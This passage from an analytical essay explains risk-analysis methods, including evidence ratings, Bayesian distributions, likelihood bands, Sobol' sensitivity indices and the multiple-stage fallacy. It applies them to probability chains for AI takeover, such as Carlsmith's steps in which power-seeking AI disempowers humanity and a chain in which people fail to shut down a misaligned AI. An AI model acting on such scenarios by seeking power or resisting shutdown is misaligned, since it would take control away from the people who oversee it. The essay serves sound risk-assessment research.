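Each input would have to rise by 50% to change the decision, but the sensitivity ratings differ because Flage and Aven ask whether a change is realistic. Such a rise is very unlikely for the power cut, because if its true chance were 15%, there would be less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing 60 or fewer outages in 600 years of records. For the crew, the more pessimistic of the two engineers gives a figure of 35%, which, if right, would bring the total to 0.175% and change the decision.

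The ratings suggest that the owner should test the crew before collecting more weather records. If the two engineers' guesses are equally credible, ten realistic drills without a failure would lower the crew's figure from 20% to 5.7% and the total to 0.03%. Another 200 years of site records with 30 outages, 50% more than expected, would raise the first step's figure only to 11.3%.

The whole chain is harder to rate. Averaging ratings of minor, moderate and significant gives "moderate", which hides that the decision depends on a guess. Rating the chain by its weakest influential input is safer, but nearly every long chain will then rate as weak. Nuclear analysts have a related problem when they add up the risks from several hazards, because they may understand one hazard much better than another. One proposed solution scores the assumptions, data and understanding behind each risk model, then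 combines the scores. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in safety arguments, using a logic with a third value besides true and false.

Flage and Aven's scheme is less informative for AI. Nobody has failure data for systems that don't yet exist, and under the scheme missing data alone make an input's uncertainty significant. All of Carlsmith's steps would therefore get the worst rating, although people broadly agree about the incentives to build advanced AI and disagree sharply about whether humanity could contain it. Pedigree scores can separate such steps, because a step may score 0 for data and still score well on other criteria. Tekhdi and Aven (2023), in *A classification system for characterizing the integrity and quality of evidence*, likewise count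 assumptions and models, as well as data, as evidence.

### Does a distribution make ratings unnecessary?

A Bayesian statistician may object that rating the strength of evidence separately duplicates what probability distributions already do. Beta(2, 3) and Beta(40, 60) have the same mean, 0.4, but the second represents much more evidence. An analyst who knows little should give a wide distribution, and one who knows a lot should give a narrow one. The model can then use the widths in its calculations, which it can't do with a verbal rating such as "moderate". In *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Abrahamsson (2002) compared several ways of treating uncertainty, using an ammonia store as a case study, and judged the Bayesian approach the most promising.

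Numbers are also easier to prove wrong, a point Murray and colleagues make in favour of quantitative AI risk models. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and damage stays level, the model clearly needs review. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to falsify. A rating of "significant uncertainty" has the same weakness, because two assessors can disagree about it without either being shown to be wrong.

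Even a Bayesian's distribution can be a guess. One analyst may arrive at Beta(2, 3) after observing a handful of cases, while another may pick it because 40% sounds right and the curve looks wide enough. The simulation treats the two inputs identically. An overconfident analyst can even enter Beta(40, 60) without observing any cases, and the model will give her guess as much weight as if she had observed a hundred. Berner and Flage (2016), in *Strengthening quantitative risk assessments by systematic treatment of uncertain assumptions*, point out that the numbers from a risk assessment can be more or less well founded, depending on the models, data and assumptions behind them.

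The Bayesian can respond by putting probabilities on the assumptions too. Suppose the crude gas model gives a 5% chance of ignition, but the analyst thinks there is a 25% chance that it badly underestimates how far the gas spreads and that the right figure is 20%. Her overall probability should be 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% = 8.75%. When analysts can specify an alternative like this, they should report the combined figure rather than 5% with a note that the model is crude, because the note leaves readers to work out the correction themselves.

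But the one in four and the 20% are new guesses. The analyst could ask how good the evidence is for them too, but she has to stop at some point. She also can't assign a probability to an assumption she doesn't know she is making. *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* calls such assumptions tacit and gives the example of a belief about how a system works. Abrahamsson favoured the Bayesian approach, but also found that doubts about an analysis's completeness and general quality are inherently hard to quantify.

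Ratings of the evidence are useful even if the analyst is perfectly consistent, because other people use her results. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) question the position that "probability is perfect" and call for a broader framework that accounts for the separation between analysts and decision makers. A probability distribution represents the analyst's beliefs, and a regulator who doesn't share them needs to know whether they rest on test results or on one engineer's opinion before deciding how far to adopt them.

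A good analysis includes both a distribution and a rating. The distribution should include every doubt the analyst can express as a number, because otherwise the mean will be wrong. The rating should describe where the distribution came from. If someone submits a narrow distribution with a poor pedigree, a reviewer has a specific reason to ask for a wider one.

### Order-of-magnitude bands

Another response to weak evidence is to stop asking for precise values. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have assessors place likelihood and severity in coarse bands, each of which may span an order of magnitude. A ten-level matrix then combines the two, according to Murray and colleagues. The assessors work from tables with concrete reference points and document their assumptions and doubts at every step. A workbook compiles the results into a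 report card. Touzet and colleagues call such approaches semi-quantitative and give the UK's National Risk Register as an example. The register plots likelihood categories against impact categories so that readers can compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, because assessors who put all their effort into one well-known scenario may miss a worse one. Bands suit this aim because ten-fold differences are enough for a first ranking of many threats. An assessor may have good reason to place a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 even if they can't defend the difference between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000.

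Bands work much less well for the steps of a chain like Carlsmith's. The top likelihood band runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1, and all six of his values fall inside it. Multiplying six such bands together gives a total anywhere from one in a million to certainty. If the analyst replaces the band with a single number, the total depends on which number she picks. The ordinary midpoint, 55%, gives 2.8%, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 31.6%, gives 0.1%. Neither is close to Carlsmith's 5.1%, because the band doesn't distinguish 40% from 95%. Wisakanto and colleagues' suggested formula has only three factors (that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm results), so the problem is smaller there but remains.

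The loss is smaller for rare events. If the ranges for three independent steps each span a factor of ten, the range for their product spans a factor of 1,000. But if the true values are equally likely to lie anywhere in their ranges on a logarithmic scale, the product has a 90% chance of falling within a central range that spans a factor of about 46. The logarithmic midpoint still understates the mean, by a factor of 1.24 for each step and 1.9 for the product of all three.

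Whether bands are precise enough for the total depends on the decision. Carlsmith's total of 5.1% rises to 7.9% when step 1 is set to 100%, but both figures fall in the 1% to 10% band. The modified version's 15.2% falls in the 10% to 100% band. The Future Fund's thresholds for a major change, 7% and 35%, each fall inside a band, so the fund couldn't have used an estimate of 1% to 10%, or of 10% to 100%, to decide whether to make that change.

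Strong and weak evidence also look the same in bands unless assessors record the difference. In the storm example, 600 years of records put the chance of a power cut between about 8% and 12%, while the guesses about the crew were 5% and 35%. Both ranges cross the boundary at 10%, so an assessor who marked every band an input might belong to would mark the same two bands for each. The documentation that Wisakanto and colleagues require is therefore as important as the bands themselves. Keeping it up to date is still an unsolved problem, and Jackson and colleagues include the tracking of model assumptions among the open questions in AI risk modelling.

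## Which inputs can be fixed with little error?

Fixing an input that is independent of the others at its mean leaves the mean risk unchanged but narrows the range of possible risks. The amount of narrowing depends on the input's total sensitivity index, the share of the result's variance that involves the input, alone or together with others. If the index is small and the inputs are independent, an analyst can fix the input near its mean with little error. A small index is a less reliable sign of little error when inputs are correlated or when the decision depends on extreme results. It also doesn't rule out a large error from fixing several inputs at values that are all too low.

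### First-order and total indices

In the earlier example of two unrelated inputs, each equally likely to be 20% or 60%, the product has a mean of 16% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The variance is the square of that, 144.

The first-order index of an input X is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the value of X. With Y for the result,

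S = Var(E[Y given X]) / Var(Y).

The mean product is 8% if she learns that the first input is 20%, and 24% if she learns that it is 60%. These two means have a variance of 64, so the first-order index is 64/144 = 0.44.

The total index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if she learned every input except X:

T = E[Var(Y given all inputs except X)] / Var(Y).

If the second input is 20%, the product is either 4% or 12%, with a variance of 16. If the second input is 60%, the product is either 12% or 36%, with a variance of 144. The average of these two variances is 80, and the overall variance of the product is also 144, so the total index of the first input is 80/144 = 0.56.

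The two indices differ by 0.11 because the inputs interact. The first input makes a difference of 8 points when the second is low and 24 points when it is high. The total index is the one to use for deciding which inputs to fix, because an input with a small first-order index can still have a large effect through interactions. Statisticians call both measures Sobol' indices.

### How large is the error?

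*Estimating the approximation error when fixing unessential factors in global sensitivity analysis* (Sobol', Tarantola and colleagues, 2007) proves a theorem that links the total index to the error from fixing an input. The error is the squared difference between the full and simplified models' results, averaged over all the values that the inputs can take and divided by the variance of the full model's result. For independent inputs, this error is never less than the total index of the fixed input. If the analyst draws the fixed value at random from the input's distribution, the error is on average exactly twice the total index. The theorem also covers a group of inputs fixed together, with the total index of the group.

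When the other inputs are held at particular values, the full result still varies with the input that the analyst wants to fix, but the simplified model gives only one number. The mean of the full result is the number with the smallest mean squared error, and that error equals the variance. Averaging this variance over the other inputs and dividing by the total variance of the result gives the total index, so no fixed value can bring the scaled error below that index. If the fixed value is drawn at random from the input's distribution, the full and simplified results are two independent draws from the same distribution, and their mean squared difference is twice the variance.

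The two-input example confirms both parts. If the analyst fixes the first input at 40%, the simplified model gives 8% when the true result is 4% or 12%, and 24% when it is 12% or 36%. The mean squared error is 80, or 0.56 after scaling, which is the smallest error any fixed value can give. Fixing the input at either 20% or 60% doubles the scaled error to 1.11. That is worse than ignoring both inputs and always answering 16%, which has a scaled error of 1.

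Sobol' and colleagues tested the theorem on a function that multiplies eight independent factors, much as a chain multiplies its steps. The fourth most influential input had a total index of 0.010. When they fixed it at each of 100 evenly spaced values, the average error was 0.020, matching the theorem's prediction. Fixing the five least influential inputs together raised the average error only to 0.022.

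These figures describe squared errors, so a scaled error of 0.01 means that the typical error is the square root of 0.01, or 10% of the result's standard deviation. Sobol' and colleagues show that more than half of randomly chosen values give a scaled error below three times the total index, but their theorem doesn't limit how large the error can be for the rest.

### The total index of a step in a chain

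For a chain of independent steps, the analyst can calculate the indices from each input's mean and standard deviation, without a simulation. Let c be an input's standard deviation divided by its mean. The mean of the squared input is then the squared mean times (1 + c²). Because the inputs are independent, these factors multiply along the chain. If M is the product of the means,

Var(Y) = M² × [product of (1 + c_j²) over all steps − 1].

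If the analyst knew every input except the one at step i, the remaining variance would on average be M² × c_i² times the product of (1 + c_j²) over the other steps. Dividing this by Var(Y) gives

T_i = c_i² × [product of (1 + c_j²) over the other steps] / [product of (1 + c_j²) over all steps − 1].

Suppose three steps have means of 50%, 40% and 10%, with standard deviations of about 16, 13 and 10 points. Their values of c² are 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0. The product of 1 + c² over all steps is 1.1 × 1.1 × 2 = 2.42, so the denominator is 1.42. The first two steps each have a total index of 0.1 × 1.1 × 2 / 1.42 = 0.155, and the third has 1.0 × 1.1 × 1.1 / 1.42 = 0.852. The mean risk is 2% and its standard deviation is 2.4 points. Fixing the first step at its mean causes a typical error of 0.9 points, while fixing the third causes one of 2.2 points, nearly as large as the standard deviation of the risk.

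In a chain, the mean is always the best value at which to fix an independent input. If the analyst fixes step i at a value v, and the input has mean m and standard deviation s, the scaled error is

T_i × [1 + ((v − m)/s)²].

At the mean, the second term is zero and the error equals the total index. One standard deviation away, the error is twice as large, and five standard deviations away it is 26 times as large. A small total index therefore doesn't guarantee that an input can be fixed safely at a value far out in the tail, although Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2021) write in *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models* that it guarantees this for any value the input can take.

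Applying the method to Carlsmith's chain requires assuming how uncertain he is at each step. Suppose his evidence for each value is equivalent to nine comparable cases, as in the beta distributions described earlier.

| Step | Value | Standard deviation (points) | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI systems become feasible | 65% | 15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
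| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 15 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 5. They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 15 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 7 | 0.01 | 0.015 |

Step 6 is the best candidate for fixing. Fixing it at 95% causes a typical error of about half a percentage point in the total, which has a mean of 5.1% and a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Steps 3 and 5 need their full distributions.

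Step 6 would have a fairly low total index even if Carlsmith's estimate for it were as uncertain as a mean of 95% allows. An uncertain probability with mean m has the largest variance when its only possible values are 0% and 100%, so its c² can't exceed (1 − m)/m, which is 0.053 for step 6. With the other five distributions unchanged, the total index of step 6 could be at most 0.14. For this reason, inputs near 100% are often safe to fix at their means, provided that other inputs are much more uncertain.

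T_i also has a lower limit of c_i² / (1 + c_i²), whatever the other steps look like. An index below 0.01 therefore requires a standard deviation of no more than about a tenth of the mean. For an input with a mean of 40%, that is at most about 4 percentage points. *Assessing the predictive impact of factor fixing with an adaptive uncertainty-based approach* (Wang, Guillaume and colleagues, 2022) lists 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 among the cut-offs that modellers have used. Few guessed inputs in a catastrophe model would have an index below 0.01.

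### When variance is the wrong measure

The mean and the typical error can both look acceptable even when the simplified model leaves out the extremes. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the function (0.5x₁ + x₂)², where each input is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The true mean is 0.67. Fixing x₁ at 0.5 gives a mean of 0.64, which might be close enough. The mean changes because the function squares x₁, so the product-of-means result doesn't apply. But the full function ranges from 0 to 2.25, while the simplified one ranges only from 0.06 to 1.56. One in sixteen of the full function's results falls above the simplified range and another one in sixteen falls below it.

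In that example x₁ has a total index of 0.22, so a careful analyst would probably not fix it. The same thing can happen with a smaller index. Suppose one step is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, and an independent second step is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The total risk is then equally likely to be 0.8%, 1.2%, 7.2% or 10.8%. The first step has a total index of 0.09, low enough to be fixed under a cut-off of 0.1. Fixing it at 50% leaves two possible risks, 1% and 9%. The mean is still 5%, but the chance that the risk exceeds 10% falls from one in four to zero, so a regulator with a 10% limit would wrongly conclude from the simplified model that the risk cannot exceed the limit.

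Wang and colleagues recommend choosing an error measure to suit the purpose. If the result has a lopsided distribution and the decision depends on rare events, the analyst can measure how much fixing the inputs changes the probability of failure, or the average of the worst few per cent of results. To do this she has to run both the full and simplified models, because the sensitivity indices don't contain this information.

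Taking the logarithm of the estimate can also change the ranking of inputs. The variance of a product depends mostly on its highest values, whereas on a logarithmic scale a fall from 1% to 0.01% counts as much as a rise from 1% to 100%. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the inputs no longer interact and each independent input has one fixed share of the variance.

The ordinary and logarithmic scales can rank inputs very differently, as Sandberg and colleagues' ranges for the Drake equation show. On the ordinary scale, the chain formula gives the highest total index, 0.89, to L, the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. The fraction of habitable planets that develop life, f_l, ranks fifth of the seven inputs, at 0.50. On the logarithmic scale, f_l accounts for about 99% of the variance, because it may be dozens of orders of magnitude below its mean.

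The logarithmic ranking better shows which inputs matter when estimating the chance that humanity is alone. The chance that N, the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy, is below 1 falls from 52% to about 45% when L is fixed at its mean, and to about one in eight when f_l is fixed as in the earlier example.

The Drake equation is also an extreme example of interactions. The first-order index of L is 0.012, and the seven first-order indices add up to about 0.02. The remaining 98% of the variance comes from combinations of inputs that are high at the same time. An analyst who fixed every input with a first-order index below 0.02 would fix all seven and remove all of the spread in the result.

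### The indices depend on the assumed distributions

An index is reliable only if the distributions used to calculate it are. If Carlsmith's evidence for step 3 were equivalent to a hundred cases instead of nine, and his six probabilities stayed the same, the total index of step 3 would fall from 0.38 to 0.06 and that of step 5 would rise from 0.38 to 0.52. An analyst who is overconfident about a step may therefore calculate a low index for it and conclude that she can safely fix it, even though it is the step that most needs a wider distribution.

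In *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, Hart and Gremaud (2018) check how much an index depends on the assumed input distributions. They look for the small change in those distributions that would alter the index most, then recalculate the index by reweighting their existing model runs. The check needs no new runs, which is useful when each run is slow. In a simple chain, the analyst can instead enter a wider standard deviation for the suspect step and apply the formula again.

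### Dependent inputs

When inputs are dependent, fixing an input can cause error even if its total index is zero. Suppose the two inputs from the first example are either both 20% or both 60%. Knowing one is then enough to know the other, so no variance remains and each has a total index of zero. But fixing one at 40% removes the correlation and lowers the mean risk from 20% to 16%, with a scaled error of 0.31.

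Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An Approximation Theoretic Perspective of Sobol' Indices with Dependent Variables*, explain that in such cases the total index measures the error of the best possible approximation that doesn't use the input. That approximation may use the other inputs to predict the missing one. In the example, it squares the remaining input, which gives exactly the right result. The total index is still a lower limit on the error from fixing the input, but the mean may be a bad value to fix it at.

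Hart and Gremaud therefore suggest replacing a dependent input with its conditional mean instead of fixing it at its overall mean. The conditional mean is the input's average value given the values of the other inputs. If the second input is 20% in a particular draw, the analyst enters 20% for the first as well.

One of their test cases adds five correlated inputs, each multiplied by a constant. The most heavily weighted input has a total index of only 0.0087, because the other four predict it almost perfectly. Replacing it with its mean conditional on the other four gives a scaled error of 0.0087, whereas fixing it at its overall mean gives 0.245, about 28 times as much.

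When inputs are dependent, fixing several with small indices can also cause a large error, because the group's total index can exceed the sum of its members' indices. With independent inputs, it never exceeds that sum. In Hart and Gremaud's test case, the two most heavily weighted inputs have indices of 0.0087 and 0.0196, but their joint index is 0.4228. Each is easy to predict while the other is still in the model, but the remaining three inputs can't replace both.

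This problem can affect AI risk models that keep each expert's answers together. If one expert gives high values at every step and another gives low values, an expert's answer at one step partly predicts their answers at the others. Each step may then have a small total index even though the experts' overall disagreement accounts for much of the variance. Before fixing several such steps, the analyst should calculate their joint index or compare the full and simplified models directly.

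### Changing one input at a time

Many analysts test their models by changing one input, returning it to its usual value, and moving on to the next. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) calls this the most popular form of sensitivity analysis in the literature and gives a geometric proof that it is inefficient.

With two inputs, a square can represent every combination of their values, with the usual values at its centre. An analyst who changes one input at a time moves only left and right or up and down from the centre, so she stays inside the largest circle that fits in the square and never reaches the corners, where both inputs are extreme. The circle covers 79% of the square, but with six inputs the corresponding ball covers only 8% of the possible combinations. With ten inputs it covers 0.25%, so Saltelli (2016) concludes that this method leaves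 the other 99.75% unexplored. That figure is an understatement, since the analyst tests only a few points inside the ball.

In the storm example, she can miss errors that change the decision only in combination. The estimate is 0.1%, and the owner's threshold for buying a second generator is 0.15%. Raising any one input by 30% doesn't change the decision, but raising two by 30% does, because the estimate is then 0.169%. Raising all three by only 15% also puts the estimate above the threshold, at 0.152%.

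In a simple chain, the analyst can predict such combinations by multiplying, but they are harder to foresee in a Bayesian network, where a change in one probability may matter only under certain conditions. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) gives an example with two medical tests and a disease. Changing the probability of a positive result on just one test has very little effect on the calculated probability of disease, but raising both probabilities together increases it steeply. An analyst who varied one input at a time might therefore fix both, which would remove the combination that matters most.

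Sobol' indices avoid this problem because they average over combinations of all the inputs, but they usually take many more model runs. In a test with 21 inputs, Wang and colleagues needed 18,400 runs to rank the inputs by total index. A method that changes one input at a time, starting from many different points, needed 1,760 runs and identified the same nine inputs as safe to fix.

### Small errors in the same direction

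Fixing several inputs together can cause a noticeable error, even if each seems safe to fix alone. Wang and colleagues' 21-input function is a product of independent factors, and ten of its inputs have total indices below 0.01. Fixing all ten at the value that causes the least error still produced an average absolute error of 7.7% of the mean result, more than the 6% they were willing to accept.

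The choice of fixed value made an even larger difference for the six least influential inputs, whose total indices are all below 0.0001. With the best fixed values, the average error was under 2%. When Wang and colleagues moved all six inputs to one end of their ranges, the average error rose to as much as 7.4%. Moving one input to that end raises the result by only 1% to 1.4%, but the increases multiply. If the fixed values were chosen at random, their errors would partly cancel, which is why the theorem's average, twice the total index, is so low. The errors don't cancel this way when an analyst consistently chooses cautious or optimistic values.

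In SaferAI's models of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues take a shortcut that carries this risk. They don't ask experts how AI would change the success rate of steps that attackers already complete more than 85% of the time without it. They reason that these rates have little room to rise, so estimating the increase adds little value. The shortcut saves experts' time, which is scarce. Even with it, one risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work.

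The reasoning is sound for a single step, because a probability of 85% can rise by a factor of at most 1/0.85 = 1.18. But an attack may include several such steps, and if AI helps with one it may well help with the others. The combined increase is at most a factor of 1.38 for two steps and 1.63 for three. An estimate that leaves out the increases for three steps could be too low by more than a third.

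Suppose an attack has three steps that each succeed 86% of the time and a difficult fourth step that succeeds 10% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds 6.4% of the time. Experts expect AI to raise the difficult step to 20%. If the other three stay at 86%, the estimated success rate is 12.7%, twice the original. But if AI also raises each of those three to 98%, the true rate is 18.8%, about three times the original.

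A total index wouldn't reveal this error. If the experts all agree that each of the three steps is close to 86% without AI, the inputs have almost no variance, but 86% is still the wrong value for a world with AI. The product-of-means result doesn't help either, because the analyst has fixed the inputs below their means for that world.

A better rule would apply the 85% limit to the product of all the omitted steps. The omissions then couldn't make the total too low by a factor of more than 1.18. Three equally likely steps would each need a baseline of about 95%. The analyst can also recalculate the total with every omitted step set to 100%, which gives 20% in the example. If 12.7% and 20% lead to the same decision, she doesn't need to ask the experts about those steps.

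Setting steps that already have a high success rate to 100% limits the error only if AI makes them easier, because their success rates can't rise much further. If defenders also use AI, attackers' success rate on a step might fall from 85% to 40%, which would cut the total estimate by more than half. The shortcut is therefore unsuitable for models that include AI-assisted defence.

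## Does merging, splitting or dropping steps change the estimate?

Merging or splitting steps leaves the total unchanged if the analyst's probabilities are consistent. Dropping a step that must occur raises the total, and leaving out an alternative route to the disaster lowers it. But people often give inconsistent numbers, so they may get a different total after dividing the same story into more steps. Critics of Carlsmith's estimate argue that this effect made it much too low.

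### What the arithmetic requires

Merging two steps doesn't change the estimate, because P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). Carlsmith puts his last two steps at 40% and 95%. Merging them gives one step at 38%, and the total stays at 5.1%. Someone who splits a 38% step has to choose two values that multiply to 38%.

Dropping a required step amounts to setting it to 100%, so it divides the total by that step's probability. Carlsmith's total rises from 5.1% to 12.8% without step 3, which he puts at 40%, but only to 5.4% without step 6. Leaving out an alternative route lowers the total. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes that skip a step, which would bring his total to between 6% and 7%.

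Splitting a step can also turn something optional into a requirement. In the storm example, the generator has a 5% chance of failing. Suppose an engineer thinks floodwater will reach the generator in 10% of such storms, and that it fails 41% of the time if the water reaches it and 1% of the time if not. The full calculation, 10% × 41% + 90% × 1%, still gives 5%. If she makes the flood a step in the chain, she keeps only the first term, 4.1%. The total risk falls from 0.1% to 0.082% because the chain leaves out failures of a dry generator.

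### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the way a long list of steps can make almost any event seem improbable. Max Harms, a researcher at the institute, quotes Yudkowsky's account of the three mistakes behind it. People don't revise their beliefs enough when they suppose the earlier steps have happened. They overlook other ways of reaching a step, so they treat optional steps as necessary. They also prefer middling probabilities, so every extra step lowers the final estimate.

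The usual example is a 2015 forecast by the election analyst Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, his chance of surviving all six was 1.6%. Trump won, but that alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong. The more serious objection is that a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first looked.

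Suppose a candidate faces six stages and has a 10% chance of being strong. A strong candidate passes each stage 90% of the time, and any other candidate passes each stage 40% of the time. The chance of passing the first stage is therefore 45%, and using 45% for all six gives a 0.8% chance of passing them all. But each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong, so the correct conditional probabilities are 45%, 50%, 58%, 68%, 77% and 83%. Their product is 5.7%, about seven times as much.

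Avoiding extreme probabilities causes an error even when the steps are unrelated. If a 90% step is split into three equally likely parts, each part needs a probability of 96.5%. A forecaster who never goes above 90% will give the three parts a combined probability of at most 73%.

The chain formula is valid for any number of steps, so it isn't the source of these problems. A list of fifty steps gives the same answer as a list of two if every value is properly conditional on the earlier steps and the analyst adds the other routes separately. The dispute is about whether people can supply such values.

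A more recent dispute concerns a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, estimated the risk from AI systems that are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers didn't intend. He used five steps:

| Step, given the earlier ones | Value |
|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligent AI agents | 90% |
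| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods also fail | 30% |
| People don't shut the AI down after a near miss | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |
| Product | 2.6% |

The blogger knew about the fallacy but denied committing it, because he had explicitly conditioned each value on the earlier steps. He thought Trump's stages were different because a candidate who got through the first three would very probably get through the rest. In the AI case, he thought better methods could still work even if ordinary training failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities of all the claims an argument needs.

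Harms replies that intending to condition on the earlier steps isn't enough. He particularly objects that the blogger takes an "outside view" of each step, falling back on general uncertainty instead of working out what the world would be like by then. He parodies this with a forecaster who assigns a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, which implies a 63% chance that it kills everyone. The steps in this example are requirements for survival, so the same habit makes the risk look too high.

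Harms also objects that the chain omits other routes, including people who deliberately use a superintelligence to do something horrific. The blogger had given that route 8%, about three times the 2.6% product of his five steps. If both figures are right, the probability of at least one of the two disasters is between 8% and 10.6%, depending on how much they overlap.

### Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's 5%

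In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5% estimate mostly reflects the number of steps. He argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

Carlsmith's numbers fit this explanation only loosely. His six values have a geometric mean of 61% and multiply to about 5%. Three steps at 61% would give 23%, but his three-step version also came to about 5%. This is weak evidence that he was consistent, because he may have chosen the three values knowing the six-step result.

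Soares's own total fell from 77% with three steps to 69% with six. For the six steps, he quickly chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. He suspects that he hadn't fully corrected for the fallacy himself, but rounding could also explain the difference. He was choosing values to the nearest five percentage points, and adding 2.5 points to each of the four values below 100% brings the total back to 77%.

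Weak conditioning in the second half of Carlsmith's chain can't account for most of the gap between 5% and 77%. Even if steps 4, 5 and 6 were all certain, his first three values would cap the total at 20.8%. To reach 77%, he would also have to change his mind about whether the AI systems will be feasible by 2070, whether people will have strong incentives to build them, or how hard it will be to make them safe. Soares thinks the gap is too large to explain without real disagreement about AI. He expects nobody to solve alignment in the short time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first disastrous one. Carlsmith expects years of useful experiments with weaker systems, and gives some weight to the possibility that alignment is fairly easy.

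The criticism is stronger at step 5, where Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that an AI system that has done over $1 trillion of damage goes on to disempower humanity. Soares argues that few systems would be capable of doing that much damage but not of disempowering humanity. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking about revising this step to make the two more strongly related. Changing the 40% to 60% would raise his total estimate to 7.7%.

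He is less worried about missing routes. A step is necessary if every version of the catastrophe includes it, and he thinks this is true of nearly all stories in which steps 4 to 6 matter. His main candidates for missing routes are worlds without strong incentives to build the systems, and worlds where alignment is easy but people still get it wrong. He doubts these worlds account for more than half of the risk. If they accounted for half, the total would be about 10%.

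Carlsmith also argues that a shorter list is not always better. He says a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be split into its parts, because each is a separate improbable event. If one hidden factor links several steps, he recommends making it a premise of its own, as with Trump's skill as a campaigner. For AI, the factor might be a sudden jump in capabilities or the general incompetence of institutions. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe needs about three separate claims in any event: that advanced AI arrives, that alignment is difficult, and that people fail to solve it.

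Soares doubts that using three steps solves the problem, because survival still requires only that one of them fail. He suggests also writing down a list of things that must all go right. In his illustration, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Values of 50%, 75% and 60% would give a 22.5% chance of survival. (He says these aren't his own estimates.)

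Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold. If the chance of survival is 100% when they all hold and 30% otherwise, the overall chance is 46%, about twice the chance that all three hold. Soares's list for survival can therefore overstate the risk in the same way that a list for catastrophe can understate it. Writing both lists is still a good test of consistency. A forecaster whose two lists imply a 5% and a 77% risk has to change some of the values or admit that one list treats optional conditions as necessary.

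### Experiments on splitting and omission

Psychologists have tested how people's estimates change when a list of possibilities changes. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked what share of failures each branch caused. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants saw a version with three of the named branches removed. They should have moved the whole share of the missing branches into "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it:

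| Named branches removed | Expected share for "all other problems" | Share people gave |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

The expected shares come from the answers of the group that saw the full tree. The other two groups moved only about 16% and 28% of the missing share to "all other problems", and spread the rest over the other branches they could see. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing. In another experiment, dividing one branch into two increased the total share people gave it.

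Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found a similar effect in 1994 when they asked about causes of death in the United States. One group put the probability of death from natural causes at 58%. Others judged the parts separately, giving 22% for heart attack, 18% for cancer and 33% for all other natural causes, for a total of 73%. Tversky and Koehler explained that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description reminds them of possibilities they would otherwise overlook.

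Later studies agree only in part. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that some people who see a shortened fault tree stretch the remaining categories to cover the missing causes. If so, a low answer for "all other problems" doesn't always mean that people have forgotten those causes. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that naming typical examples of a category within a single question made little difference to its judged probability, but naming unusual ones lowered it, apparently because they drew attention away from the likelier cases.

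These experiments divided a category into alternatives, whereas Carlsmith divided a scenario into events that must all happen. They may still be relevant, because each event that might not happen is a way to avoid catastrophe. For example, Carlsmith's first step leaves a 35% chance that the systems aren't feasible by 2070, and his second adds a 13% chance that they are feasible but nobody has strong incentives to build them. If people judge each way of avoiding catastrophe to be more likely when it is named, splitting the scenario into more steps will lower the risk estimate. But a forecaster who considers one step at a time makes a series of yes-or-no judgements, which the experiments on cars and causes of death didn't test.

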